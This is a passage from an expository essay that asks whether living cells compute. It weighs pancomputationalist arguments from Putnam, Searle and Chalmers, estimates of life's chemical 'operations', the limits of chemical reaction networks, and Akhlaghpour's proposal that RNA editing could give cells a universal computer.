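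Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues say that mathematics alone can neither establish nor rule out non-computational processes in living things. Physicists have proved that some mathematical models of physical systems are undecidable, but each proof relies on something infinite, such as unlimited space or precision, and nobody knows whether nature contains anything like that. But scientists build nearly all their models from computable functions, so the success of those models doesn't rule out non-computational processes that they omit.

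Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands cite an experiment by Garvie and colleagues as a hint of what might be left out. Garvie's team used an evolutionary search, rather than human design, to choose the sizes and connections of transistors on a chip so that the circuit could steer a robot by sight. The best circuits worked well, but they got worse when the team moved them to another chip, or even to another part of the same chip, because they had come to depend on tiny physical quirks of the place where they evolved. Algorithms that researchers wrote from a detailed analysis of the circuits failed to reproduce the robot's behaviour.

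Here a search made use of features of a chip that no engineer had thought to list, much as evolution made use of the air in a fish's lung. But the failure of those algorithms shows only that they left out some of the physics that mattered, and a more detailed simulation might have succeeded.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands complain that cognitive scientists have treated the Church–Turing thesis as a limit on minds, when it is a thesis about computation. They want researchers to look seriously for a biological or mental process that exceeds the limit, and they suggest agency, the ability to decide what to do, as a candidate. If every mental process is computable and has ordinary causes, they argue, our experience of making decisions must be false. But an uncomputable process wouldn't obviously make that experience true. If random radioactive decays in the brain determined what someone did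 next, the choice would be harder to predict but hardly more their own.

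## Can any physical system be read as a computer?

Rosen and Kauffman looked for something in life that no computer could do. Some philosophers have the opposite worry, that computation is too easy to find. If the right encoding can match any object to any program, then a bacterium and the gravel in its pond both compute, and calling life a computation doesn't distinguish it from nonliving things.

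### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state machine without inputs or outputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof before disputing it.

A machine that switches back and forth between two states, A and B, goes through ABABABA in seven one-minute steps. Putnam assumes that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice, because radiation from some natural clock is always reaching it. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the conditions the rock passes through in one minute therefore differ from those in any other minute. We can use *a* for any condition it is in during minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7, and *b* for any condition during minutes 2, 4 and 6. The rock then goes through *abababa*, and if we read *a* as A and *b*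 as B, it has run the machine. For a machine that goes through ABCABCA, we only have to group the minutes differently.

Two years later, Searle (1990) reached a similar conclusion with less detail in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same form as the program, and that a big enough wall would be running every program. He contrasted computers with carburettors, which nobody can make out of pigeons because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer only needs parts that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and people can treat almost anything that way.

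Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall example. He cared more about his claim that nothing is a 0 or a 1 except to somebody who uses it as one, which he thought would hold under any tighter definition.

### Inputs that never occurred

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched the rock to one run of the machine, not to the machine itself. A machine's table gives the next state however the machine reached its current one. Putnam's grouping records only which states followed which between 12:00 and 12:07. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that belongs to neither group. And if the table includes states that this run never reaches, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

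The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example. A rock warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we read T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock seems to be flipping a bit: 0, 1, 0, 1. But in the evening, the same rock at temperature T cools instead of warming to T+1, the state we read as 1.

Chalmers then found that Putnam's argument was easy to repair. Suppose an object contains a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays where someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's states can stand for one run of the machine. With the dial at 2, they can stand for a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and so on until every state in the table has a match. The object then matches the machine's behavior from every starting state. Chalmers concluded that machines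 without inputs are too simple to be worth finding in any object, since they can only go through a fixed sequence of states.

Inputs make the matching harder, because the object has to respond correctly to inputs it never received as well as to those it did. But Chalmers found that a simple machine can still match a more complicated one that gives the same outputs. For example, one machine might print 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, its states can be grouped so that it carries out the second machine's computation.

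Chalmers's solution was to require separate parts. A Turing machine's state consists of many squares, each with its own symbol. A physical system carries out the machine only if each square corresponds to a different region of the system, and if the regions affect one another as the machine's rules require for every combination of symbols. A fake implementation can still meet these conditions, but only if each part keeps a record of all the others. With three parts, such a system triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times as large as at the start. Chalmers thought even these impossibly large systems shouldn't count, and left it to others to find the condition that excludes them.

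In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied by defending the weaker result that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the trace of a program, the sequence of states in one run. Chalmers can accept that. A film of a bacterium swimming towards sugar also goes through the right sequence, but moving the sugar would not change the film.

Chalmers accepted that even rocks compute something, because every object implements a machine with a single state, and most implement one with two. This view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls limited pancomputationalism, holds that every physical system performs some computations, but not every system performs all of them. There could still be a real difference between a bacterium and a pebble in what they compute.

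### A pointer with four positions

Wolpert and Korbel call a cell a "non-constructed" computer because no engineer chose its encoding, so a scientist has to work it out. They say an alien computer would be easier to interpret if it came with its manual.

They require the physical system to keep in step with the abstract machine. In simplified form:

f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y))

Here y is a state of the abstract machine, and φ(y) is the group of physical states that represent it. The machine's rule g turns y into its next state, and f describes how the physical system changes in the same time. The symbol ⊆ means "falls within". So if the system starts anywhere in the group for one abstract state, it must end up in the group for the next. The groups for different abstract states must not overlap.

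Suppose a pointer on a box makes a quarter turn every second, from north to east, south, west and back to north. Here are three ways to label its positions.

| Position | Counting up | Counting down | Flipping a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 00 | 00 | 0 |
| East | 01 | 11 | 1 |
| South | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| West | 11 | 01 | 1 |

With the labels in the second column, the pointer is a two-bit counter that repeatedly counts 0, 1, 2, 3 in binary. If y is 01, then φ(y) is east. The pointer moves from east to south, which is labeled 10, and the counter's rule also gives 10 after 01. With the labels in the third column, the same pointer subtracts one each second, and with those in the fourth, it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Each reading holds from any starting position.

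But some readings fail. Suppose a pointer moves clockwise in quarter turns, with north and east labelled 0 and south and west labelled 1. The 0 at north is followed by another 0, but the 0 at east is followed by a 1, so no rule can determine the next label from the current one alone.

The pointer also fails Chalmers's stricter test for a two-bit counter, because the same part holds both digits. Changing either digit means moving that part. Two switches, one for each digit, would pass the test.

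Searle is right that nothing in the box makes it count up rather than down. But it returns to its starting position every four seconds, however the positions are labelled. Similarly, a biologist who finds a cycle of four states in a cell has found something real, even if numbering the states is only a convenience.

### When the encoding does the work

The same pointer can appear to recognise prime numbers. Someone writes a number on a slip of paper, tapes it to the box, and starts the pointer at north if the number is prime or south if it isn't. After one second, they read east as "prime" and west as "not prime". The answer is always right, even for numbers nobody has tried. The slip gives each number its own physical state, so the groups don't overlap. But the person had to know whether the number was prime before setting the pointer.

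In the extreme case, the starting state already contains the result and the system only has to leave it unchanged. Wolpert and Korbel say that researchers nearly always rule out such tricks without saying so. They propose limiting the time or memory a computer would need for the encoding and decoding. A natural limit is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube.

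That limit excludes encodings that solve very hard problems in advance, but not the prime-testing pointer, because mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for primes since 2002. Most computations that biologists attribute to cells are far easier than testing primes, so an encoder could do them beforehand within a polynomial limit. For cells, the limit has to depend on the task. The encoding and decoding should be clearly easier than the computation they are supposed to reveal.

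In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers are wrong to treat the efficiency of a computation as merely practical. His approach suggests asking whether a supposed computer makes the job easier. A calculator makes it easier to multiply two long numbers. The pointer doesn't help with primes, and Searle's wall doesn't help with writing a letter, because anyone looking for the letter in the wall's molecules would have to write it first.

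Wolpert and Korbel also prove that a system that is universal under some encoding can be read as running any program. To read it as running a particular program, we keep only the starting states that contain that program. From each of those states, the system reaches the state that stands for the program's result.

This is much less surprising than Putnam's theorem, because the program has to be in the starting state. A laptop with a chess program but no payroll program is not doing the payroll. If someone showed that a cell's chemistry was universal, we would know what an engineer could make a cell do, but we would still have to find out what, if anything, an ordinary cell is computing.

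### Counting every reaction

Some physicists say that everything computes. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is a giant cellular automaton, and others have proposed that it is a quantum computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is little positive evidence for such views. If one of them is true, life is a computation, but so is every other physical process.

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, start from the premise that "the universe computes" and estimate how much of the computing living things do. Their unit is the "bio-op", a small molecular change with a biological function, and they count one whenever a living thing makes or breaks a chemical bond. Photosynthesis captures between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> watts of sunlight. A strong bond has an energy of one to three electron volts, and weaker bonds have a tenth of that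 or less. One electron volt is 1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, so at one electron volt per bond the lower figure gives:

10<sup>14</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup>) ≈ 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> operations a second

An estimate that allows for weaker bonds and more sunlight is 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> a second for all life on Earth, or 10<sup>50</sup> to 10<sup>52</sup> over four billion years.

Lloyd and Reilly put a single human body at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, about the same as all the world's digital processors together. The figures they start from, 1–10% of 100 watts at 0.1 to 1 electron volt per operation, give at most about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. A bigger problem with the comparison is that they count the chemistry in bodies but only the logical operations in processors, ignoring the constant jostling of the atoms in the chips.

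The count depends heavily on the choice of unit. They estimate that a brain performs about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second if we count every signalling molecule that binds to a nerve cell, but only a few trillion if we count the information in the nerve pulses. They also report that Philip Kurian's estimates for the whole history of life, from the same year, run from ten orders of magnitude below theirs to eight or ten above. Kurian gets the lower figure by counting certain photons in cell fibres, and the upper one by treating all the mass of living things as energy available for computing.

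At full boil, a two-kilowatt kettle turns about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules of water into steam every second, and each molecule has to break the weak bonds that hold it to its neighbours. That is more than Lloyd and Reilly's highest figure for a person. The kettle performs no bio-ops, but only because breaking these bonds has no biological function. The person therefore differs from the kettle in the function of the chemistry, not in the number of events counted. The estimate is a reasonable measure of how much chemistry life does, but it can't be evidence that the chemistry is computation, because that was the premise.

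### The cell and the rock

The table applies the restrictions to both, showing whether a reading stays correct for inputs that did not occur and whether its encoding is easier than the computation.

| Reading | Correct for other inputs? | Easy encoding? |
|---|---|---|
| A ribosome matches codons to amino acids | Yes | Yes |
| *E. coli* compares food levels now with those of a moment ago | Yes | Yes |
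| A cell runs a word processor | No | No |
| A rock in the sun flips a bit | No | Yes |
| A well-insulated rock adds two numbers | Yes | Yes |

There is excellent evidence that the cell's own molecules, including the ribosome, match RNA sequences to amino acids. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave the protein-making machinery of *E. coli* an artificial RNA made entirely of U's, and it produced a chain made only of phenylalanine, the amino acid that UUU specifies. The encoding only gives each base a letter and each amino acid a name.

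This also answers part of Searle's objection. He contrasted computing with pumping, because a heart pumps blood regardless of how anyone describes it. A ribosome that reaches the codon UUU likewise adds phenylalanine regardless of the description, and ribosomes paired the two long before people chose the letters.

A rock can add numbers under a simple encoding. A kilogram of granite takes about 800 joules to warm by one degree, so 2 and 3 can be added by giving it 1,600 joules and then 2,400, which raises its temperature by five degrees. The same method works for any pair of modest numbers, and the encoding only multiplies each number by 800. Restrictions on encoding can therefore rule out reading a wall as a word processor, but they can't rule out reading some rocks as computers, and meeting them does not distinguish life from other physical systems.

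Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, proposes to rank systems by how far they can be programmed. A tester gives a system many different inputs, compresses the record of what it does each time, and measures how much the compressed lengths vary. Rocks score zero, lamps almost zero, and brains and general-purpose computers score high. Cells should score well too, since Zenil counts genetic engineering as a way of reprogramming natural systems. But the user chooses the minimum score for counting as a computer, and a pocket calculator is a borderline case. Since a calculator clearly computes, the test seems to measure versatility rather than computation.

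Another response is to stop looking for a boundary between things that compute and things that don't. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues that computational descriptions could be informative even if every object performed every computation. He compares computational description with counting in *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?* The same pile is one deck and fifty-two cards, but "fifty-two" is still a useful answer to someone who asked how many cards there are. Neal Anderson and Piccinini reply, in the same discussion, that dividing a pile into cards respects how the pile is made up, whereas groupings like Putnam's capture nothing about how an object works. Even if Curtis-Trudel is right, he shows only that it is useful to say that a ribosome translates, and computation would not set life apart because everything else would compute too.

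The adding rock has no use for its sum, because nothing in the rock depends on whether the answer is five. It becomes part of a computation only when a person, the representational entity, reads the thermometer. By contrast, a bacterium that misjudges whether food is increasing swims the wrong way. Wolpert and Korbel suggest measuring the value of a computation by how much it improves a system's prospects, for example its long-term success in reproducing. By that measure, the rock's addition has no value to the rock. The measure excludes rocks and kettles, but a thermostat's comparison is also useful, though perhaps only to the people who installed it. The measure also covers only some of what a cell does, because digesting sugar is useful but is not a calculation.

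The leaf that rations its starch shows how an experiment could settle a disputed case. If botanists identify S and T, the two molecules whose ratio is supposed to set the rate of breakdown, they can fix the encoding in advance and then change each concentration separately, as Chalmers's condition requires. Doubling T alone should halve the rate, and doubling both should leave it unchanged, even at combinations of concentrations that never occur in a leaf at night. If the rate followed the ratio throughout, the leaf would be dividing. If it followed the sugar supply regardless of S and T, the division would exist only in the botanists' description.

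## How much computing power does a cell's chemistry have?

A leaf that divides its starch by the time left until dawn would be performing one fixed calculation, whereas a universal computer can perform any computation given the right program. Chemists know how to make molecules run any program in theory, but nobody has shown that a living cell does so unaided.

### Machines that read a tape

*Turing, von Neumann, and the computational architecture of biological machines* (Al-Hashimi, 2023) gives a rule table for DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA. The enzyme has a pocket with a lid. One base of the old strand sits in the pocket, and loose bases drift in from the fluid. A correct pair (A with T, or C with G) has a rectangular outline that lets the lid shut. A wrong pair is usually the wrong shape, so the lid only half closes.

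| State | In the pocket | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Correct pair | Lid closes | Closed |
| Open | Wrong pair | Lid half closes | Ajar |
| Open | Base already joined on | Enzyme moves along one base | Open |
| Open | Nothing left to copy | Copying stops | Halt |
| Closed | Correct pair | Enzyme takes its working shape | Catalytic |
| Closed | Base already joined on | Lid opens | Open |
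| Catalytic | Correct pair | New base joins the strand | Catalytic |
| Catalytic | Base already joined on | Working shape relaxes | Closed |
| Ajar | Wrong pair | Lid opens | Open |
| Ajar | Correct pair | Lid closes | Closed |

This procedure inserts about one wrong base in 100,000 before proofreading. Al-Hashimi classes the enzyme as a finite-state machine because it is too restricted in how it moves, writes and erases to be a Turing machine. He puts turnstiles and dishwashers in the same class, so having a rule table doesn't imply great computing power.

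He ranks the polymerase's proofreading one level higher, with machines that keep a stack of symbols and can reach only the top one. A machine with an unlimited stack can do the bracket-checking that finite-state machines cannot. But the polymerase backs up only one or two bases to remove a mistake, and a finite-state machine can do that.

The polymerase and the ribosome both read a tape, but neither can use it to store intermediate results. Even a finite-state machine becomes universal if it can run repeatedly over its own output, since each pass can carry out one step of a Turing machine. DNA polymerase can copy its own copies, but it only replaces each base with its partner, so two passes give back the original sequence. The ribosome can't make a second pass because its output is a protein, which ribosomes can't read.

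Al-Hashimi leaves open whether the ribosome and RNA polymerase (the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA) achieve universal computation through the molecules they make. Ribosomes can make a huge variety of enzymes, including some that edit DNA or RNA, so a cell's computing power depends on what its molecules can do to one another.

### Arithmetic by reaction

A chemical reaction network is a finite list of reactions among kinds of molecules in a well-stirred liquid. A molecule's position doesn't matter, so the only information is the number of molecules of each kind. *Deterministic Function Computation with Chemical Reaction Networks* (Chen, Doty and Soloveichik, 2012) gives the example X → 2Y, which doubles a number by replacing each X with two Y's, so seven X's become fourteen Y's.

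The reaction X₁ + X₂ → Y finds the smaller of two numbers. It uses up one molecule of each kind and stops when either runs out, so three X₁'s and five X₂'s give three Y's. Finding the larger number takes four reactions:

- X₁ → Z₁ + Y
- X₂ → Z₂ + Y
- Z₁ + Z₂ → K
- K + Y → nothing

If the inputs are three and five, the first two reactions make eight Y's. The third makes three K's, and each K removes one Y, so five remain.

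A network can also compute the answer to a yes-or-no question. Brijder (2018), in *Computing with Chemical Reaction Networks*, describes a network that tests whether the numbers of X's and Y's leave the same remainder when divided by three. Three X's, three Y's, or one of each can turn into a V, and any leftover X or Y destroys V's. Five X's and two Y's end up as only V's, which means yes. Five X's and three Y's leave either two X's or one Y, depending on the order of the reactions. Whatever is left destroys all the V's, which means no.

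These networks give the right answer whatever order the reactions happen in. Chen and colleagues proved that networks with this guarantee can compute exactly the semilinear functions, which are roughly those whose graphs consist of a finite number of straight pieces. They therefore can't square a number or multiply two numbers. Multiplying by one gives a line of slope one, multiplying by two gives a line of slope two, and so on, so the graph of multiplication would need infinitely many pieces.

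The difficulty arises because a network can't reliably detect that a kind of molecule is absent. Extra molecules never prevent a reaction in these networks, so no reaction can be made to start only after a molecule has run out. Suppose a chemist wants to compute half of the larger of two numbers, and adds the reaction Y + Y → P to the four above. If both numbers are two, the first reactions make four Y's, the K's should remove two of them, and the remaining two should make one P. But if all four Y's pair up before the K's reach them, they make two P's instead of one.

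### A counter machine made of reactions

A counter machine is a finite-state machine with a few counters that each hold a whole number. It can add one to a counter or subtract one from it, but if the counter is already at zero, it jumps to a different instruction instead of subtracting. Two counters are enough to make the machine universal, because a single large number can encode everything on a Turing machine's tape.

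The following program doubles the number in counter 1 and leaves the answer in counter 2. It is slightly shortened from an example in Calabrese and Doty's *Rate-independent continuous inhibitory chemical reaction networks are Turing-universal* (2024).

1. If counter 1 is above zero, subtract one and go to instruction 2. Otherwise, stop.
2. Add one to counter 2 and go to instruction 3.
3. Add one to counter 2 and go to instruction 1.

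In the chemical version of this machine, the number of M₁ molecules is the value of counter 1 and the number of M₂ molecules is the value of counter 2. A single molecule of S₁, S₂ or S₃ marks the current instruction, and H means the machine has stopped.

- S₁ + M₁ → S₂
- S₁ → H
- S₂ → S₃ + M₂
- S₃ → S₁ + M₂

If the liquid starts with one S₁ and two M₁'s, a correct run goes like this:

| Step | Reaction | M₁ left | M₂ made |
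|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S₁ + M₁ → S₂ | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | S₂ → S₃ + M₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | S₃ → S₁ + M₂ | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | S₁ + M₁ → S₂ | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | S₂ → S₃ + M₂ | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | S₃ → S₁ + M₂ | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | S₁ → H | 0 | 4 |

The second reaction is the weak point. It should happen only when no M₁ is left, but nothing stops it from happening earlier. If it happens at step 4, the machine stops with an answer of two instead of four. When one M₁ remains, the chance of this mistake is

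ε = k₂ ÷ (k₁/v + k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the rate constants of the first and second reactions and v is the volume of the liquid. If the correct reaction is 99 times as fast, the chance is 1 in 100. That may sound acceptable, but a program that makes 100 such tests has only a 37% chance of getting through them all without a mistake.

Slowing the second reaction by a fixed amount only postpones the trouble, since a long enough program will still go wrong. Soloveichik, Cook and colleagues (2008), in *Computation with Finite Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks*, found a way to make errors rarer as the program runs. In their design, the stopping reaction also needs a clock molecule in a particular form. The clock molecule has to drift through other forms to get there, and molecules of an "accuracy species", A, keep knocking it back. With a three-form clock, the chance of a mistake at each test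 is proportional to 1/A², where A is the number of these molecules. Each successful subtraction also produces another A. If the program starts with 1,000 of them, the total chance of error, however long the program runs, is at most a constant times

1/1000² + 1/1001² + 1/1002² + … ≈ 1/1000

Starting with ten times as many A's makes the total chance of error about ten times smaller. One fixed list of reactions can therefore simulate any Turing machine with an arbitrarily small chance of error, though the clock slows as A's accumulate. The liquid's volume also has to grow with the number of molecules, and a cell can't sustain that growth for long.

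Soloveichik and colleagues also showed why the chance of error can't be zero. Richard Karp and Raymond Miller had found a procedure that determines whether a given kind of molecule could ever appear in a given network. If a network could imitate any Turing machine perfectly, with an H able to appear only if the machine halts, this procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No algorithm can always determine whether a molecule is likely to appear, even though Karp and Miller's procedure can always determine whether it could.

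### Reactions that other molecules block

Chemists could avoid the error if M₁ blocked the reaction S₁ → H. The machine would then stop only when M₁ had run out, and exactly one reaction would be possible at each step. Networks with such inhibitors are universal without any error. Bajaj, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Equivalence of Extended Chemical Reaction Models*, describe ordinary networks as on the cusp of universality, since adding any reliable way of checking whether a molecule's count is zero makes them universal. Two other ways are to give some reactions priority over others and to produce a special molecule whenever another kind runs out. The extra power makes networks harder to predict. *Reachability with Restricted Reactions in Inhibitory Chemical Reaction Networks* (2026) notes that no algorithm can determine in general whether a network with inhibitors can reach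 a given state.

Calabrese and Doty extended the result to concentrations, which vary smoothly instead of in whole molecules. They started with a cycle in which A turns into B unless C is present, B turns into C unless A is present, and C turns into A unless B is present. Each change has to finish before the next can begin, so the cycle divides a smooth process into separate steps.

Cells are full of inhibitors. In *E. coli*, a repressor protein sits on the DNA and stops RNA polymerase from reading the genes for certain sugar-splitting enzymes. When the sugar is present, it binds to the repressor, which comes off the DNA. But Al-Hashimi points out that the repressor keeps coming and going, and the sugar changes how much of the time it spends on the DNA, so this isn't a simple on-off switch. The theorem about inhibitors assumes that a single molecule can stop a reaction completely. Real inhibitors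 let some reactions through, which brings back the chance of error, and a cell would still need some way to keep errors from building up.

### What a count can store

Storing numbers as molecule counts also takes many molecules. A memory of m bits has to distinguish 2<sup>m</sup> values, from 0 to 2<sup>m</sup> − 1, so a single count needs up to 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 molecules, or about a thousand for ten bits.

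Dolgalev, Safonov and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Total Quantitative Protein Content*, estimated that an *E. coli* cell contains about 5.8 million protein molecules. If the cell stored a number only as its total count of protein molecules, it could hold 22 bits, since 5.8 million lies between 2<sup>22</sup> (about 4.2 million) and 2<sup>23</sup> (about 8.4 million). The word "DNA" takes 24 bits at eight bits a letter. Milo (2013), in *What is the total number of protein molecules per cell volume?*, estimated three to four million molecules for a somewhat smaller cell, enough for 21 bits.

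A real counter would have far fewer molecules. The median protein in the estimates by Dolgalev and colleagues has 145 copies per cell, enough for seven bits. According to Cook, Soloveichik and colleagues, a cell has only about ten copies of the repressor that controls the sugar-splitting enzymes, enough for three bits.

A cell can save molecules by using more kinds of them. Suppose a molecule can be in either an "on" form or an "off" form. It stores one bit, and a reaction can test for "off" by requiring the "off" form, so no reaction has to detect that a molecule is absent. Twenty-two such molecules, each of a different kind, could store 22 bits. *Optimal Information Encoding in Chemical Reaction Networks* (2023) describes an error-free way to run counter machines whose counters have an upper limit, and that limit can grow exponentially with the number of kinds of molecules. But each new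 bit needs new kinds of molecules with their own reactions, so such a network, like a circuit of logic gates, can't add memory while it runs.

A polymer such as DNA or RNA has neither problem. Each position in the chain can hold any of four bases, so it stores two bits, and eleven bases can store as much information as a single count that used all of *E. coli*'s protein. *E. coli*'s genome has about 4.6 million base pairs, enough for about nine million bits. Adding to the chain doesn't require a new kind of base or a new enzyme.

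### Tapes that enzymes rewrite

In 1982 Bennett described an imaginary Turing machine that used such a chain as its tape. Different chemical units in the chain stood for different symbols. An extra chemical group attached to one of the units marked the position of the head and the machine's current state. Each rule in the table had its own enzyme, which bound only where the right state marker was attached to the right symbol. The enzyme then changed the symbol and moved the marker.

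The machine that adds one to a binary number would need six of these enzymes. One would find the "carry" marker on a 1, change the 1 to a 0, and move the marker to the next unit to the left. Nothing has to direct the enzymes, because only one fits at any moment. Bennett was mainly interested in how little energy computing requires. His reactions could run in either direction, and a slight excess of fuel molecules would push them forwards on average.

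Nobody has found enzymes like these in a cell, but cells do have something like a short rewritable tape. Some enzymes add chemical marks to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, and other enzymes remove them. These marks help keep a liver cell different from a brain cell with the same DNA. Al-Hashimi compares them to a tape of limited length that a machine can read and write freely.

Leonard Adleman built the first DNA computer in 1994. He used it to look for a path through a map of seven points connected by one-way routes. The path had to run from a given start to a given finish and pass through every point exactly once. He gave each point its own sequence of 20 bases. For each route, he made a strand that combined the second half of the origin's sequence with the first half of the destination's. Other strands paired with the points' sequences and held the route strands end to end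 while an enzyme joined them.

Huge numbers of random paths formed in the tube. Adleman kept the ones with the right start and finish, then those that were 140 bases long (seven points of 20 bases each), and then those that contained all seven points. Some DNA was left, so such a path existed. Al-Hashimi calls this the travelling salesman problem, but that is the problem of finding the shortest route, and Adleman was looking for any route that visited every point.

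The DNA formed an enormous number of paths at once, but Adleman did much of the computing himself by deciding what to keep at each stage. Another map would have needed new strands. Brijder explains a more general method that now lets chemists translate any reaction network, including one designed to run a universal program, into DNA strands that behave the same way. Soloveichik and colleagues warned that their own design would be difficult to build. Even so, these results are good evidence that chemistry can compute universally when people choose the molecules and arrange the conditions.

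### A universal computer made of RNA

Akhlaghpour thinks that cells may have done this without any help from chemists. His proposal doesn't need anything that resembles Turing's head and tape. It uses combinatory logic, a close relative of Church's lambda calculus in which a program is a string of symbols and running the program means editing the string. Four symbols are enough for universal computation:

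| Symbol | Rule | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| K | K*xy* → *x* | Delete a piece |
| C | C*xyz* → *xzy* | Swap two pieces |
| W | W*xy* → *xyy* | Copy a piece |
| B | B*xyz* → *x*(*yz*) | Put brackets round two pieces |

For example, K keeps the first of the two pieces that follow it, so it can stand for "true", and anything that keeps the second can stand for "false". C changes CK*xy* to K*yx*, which K then reduces to *y*. CK therefore keeps the second piece, so putting C in front of "true" turns it into "false".

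In a cell, short RNA sequences could stand for the four symbols, and a separate enzyme could make each kind of edit without needing to coordinate with the others. The hard part is deleting a piece, because the enzyme has to delete everything up to the matching bracket, and no finite-state machine can match brackets nested to arbitrary depth.

Akhlaghpour's solution is to match the brackets by folding the RNA. If the sequence for an opening bracket pairs with the sequence for a closing one, the two stick together and everything between them forms a loop. An enzyme can then remove the whole piece, however long it is, by cutting at the base of the loop. RNA in cells often has loops inside loops, as nested brackets would require.

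Copying is also difficult, because many animals, including humans, lack the enzymes that viruses and plants use to copy RNA directly. In another version of the scheme, the cell keeps making copies of program strands from its DNA, and the strands insert themselves into one another wherever a matching label appears. This version needs only cutting and joining. Akhlaghpour used it to write a program that adds numbers of any size, with one strand of 2,518 bases and another of 202. To add six and two, the program uses at least four copies of the longer strand and five of the shorter one.

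### Does any cell use it?

Cells already have several of the parts needed to compute with RNA. They routinely cut pieces out of RNA and join the ends, and biologists have found RNA whose pieces are in a different order from the DNA it came from. In special cases, the enzyme that normally makes RNA from DNA can also copy RNA, which is how the hepatitis delta virus reproduces in human cells. The genome may also have room for programs. Only about 1.7% of the human genome ends up in finished messenger RNA, although cells copy most of the genome into RNA of some kind. Sceptics think that no more than 15% of the genome does anything useful, but even that would leave plenty of room.

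All this shows that the proposal is possible, but it is weak evidence that it is true. Nobody has found enzymes that follow the four rules, or a strand that encodes a program for them. Few reports describe RNA that differs from its DNA in ways that known processes don't explain, and some of those reports are controversial. Akhlaghpour replies that researchers could easily have missed the evidence, because their software usually discards sequences that don't match the genome. He is right that the discarded sequences could come from a rare kind of editing, but they could just as well come from ordinary laboratory errors.

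Folding is a serious problem for the scheme. Akhlaghpour cites estimates that 20–50% of messenger RNAs can take more than one shape. In the string (*x*)(*y*), the first opening bracket might pair with the last closing one, so an enzyme would delete the wrong piece. He suggests that proteins could hold the right loops in place, or that only the strongest pairings could count as brackets.

The scheme may also be too slow. Adding two numbers takes on the order of 10,000 cuts and joins. The machinery that splices RNA in human cells needs about 30 seconds for two cuts and one join, or about ten seconds per operation. At that rate, 10,000 operations done one after another would take about 28 hours, while an average RNA molecule has a half-life of about seven hours. Many edits could happen at once, which would save time, and Akhlaghpour says his program is only an illustration. But he accepts that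 RNA could support thinking only if the edits were extremely fast or the programs much more efficient.

The argument from unexplained DNA is also much stronger for humans than for bacteria, whose genomes consist mostly of genes for proteins. If only complex organisms had an RNA computer, being alive couldn't depend on having one. Akhlaghpour suggests that the system might date back to the beginning of life, but that needs separate evidence. The idea was still a hypothesis when Middlebrooks (2024) interviewed him for *Hessameddin Akhlaghpour outlines how RNA may implement universal computation*.

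### How to recognise a natural universal computer

A laptop also has finite memory and occasionally makes mistakes, so neither can disqualify a cell. Akhlaghpour's test of whether a system can add memory without changing its rules is more useful. A cell soon runs out of room for more molecules, while a chain of bases can grow much longer. If *E. coli* contains a universal computer, it is much more likely to use chains of bases than counts of proteins.

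Akhlaghpour says that his theory would be false if biologists could remove most of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins, or replace it with random sequences, without completely disrupting development, thinking and the working of cells. That would be a fair test of the RNA proposal, but no single experiment could rule out every place where life might have a universal computer, and he adds that if his theory fails, biologists should look for one elsewhere.

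Finding one would be simpler. Biologists would need to discover enzymes in unmodified cells that reliably make a set of edits already known to be universal, such as the four in the table. They could then write a program that no cell has ever contained, add it as a strand of RNA to fluid from those cells, and predict the resulting strand. If the predictions stayed correct for new programs and longer inputs, without changing the enzymes or the code, the cell's own chemistry would be universal in the same practical sense as a laptop. To find out whether the cell uses this ability, they could disable one of the enzymes, or rewrite one of the cell's own programs, and see whether the cell's behaviour changed as they had predicted from the code.

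## Does copying oneself require a universal computer?

Agüera y Arcas's case for the living computer doesn't depend on finding such enzymes, because he holds that anything that reproduces as cells do must compute. That idea can include two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that anything that copies itself must be a universal computer. The other is that any system capable of universal computation will also allow things that copy themselves.

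### Copying without universality

Von Neumann asked what kind of machine could reproduce. Langton (1984), in *Self-reproduction in cellular automata*, asked how simple such a machine could be.

The answer depends on what counts as copying oneself, because some copying is trivial. Suppose each square on a grid is on at the next step if an odd number of the five squares made up of itself and its four neighbours are on now. A single square that is on then becomes five separate ones after two steps. Langton said that the grid's rule does all the copying and the square does none. Other researchers had excluded such cases by counting only universal constructors as self-reproducing. He objected that this also excluded every known organism, since nobody had shown that any of them is a universal constructor. He instead required that a thing direct its own copying and use its stored information as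 both instructions and data, as von Neumann's machine does.

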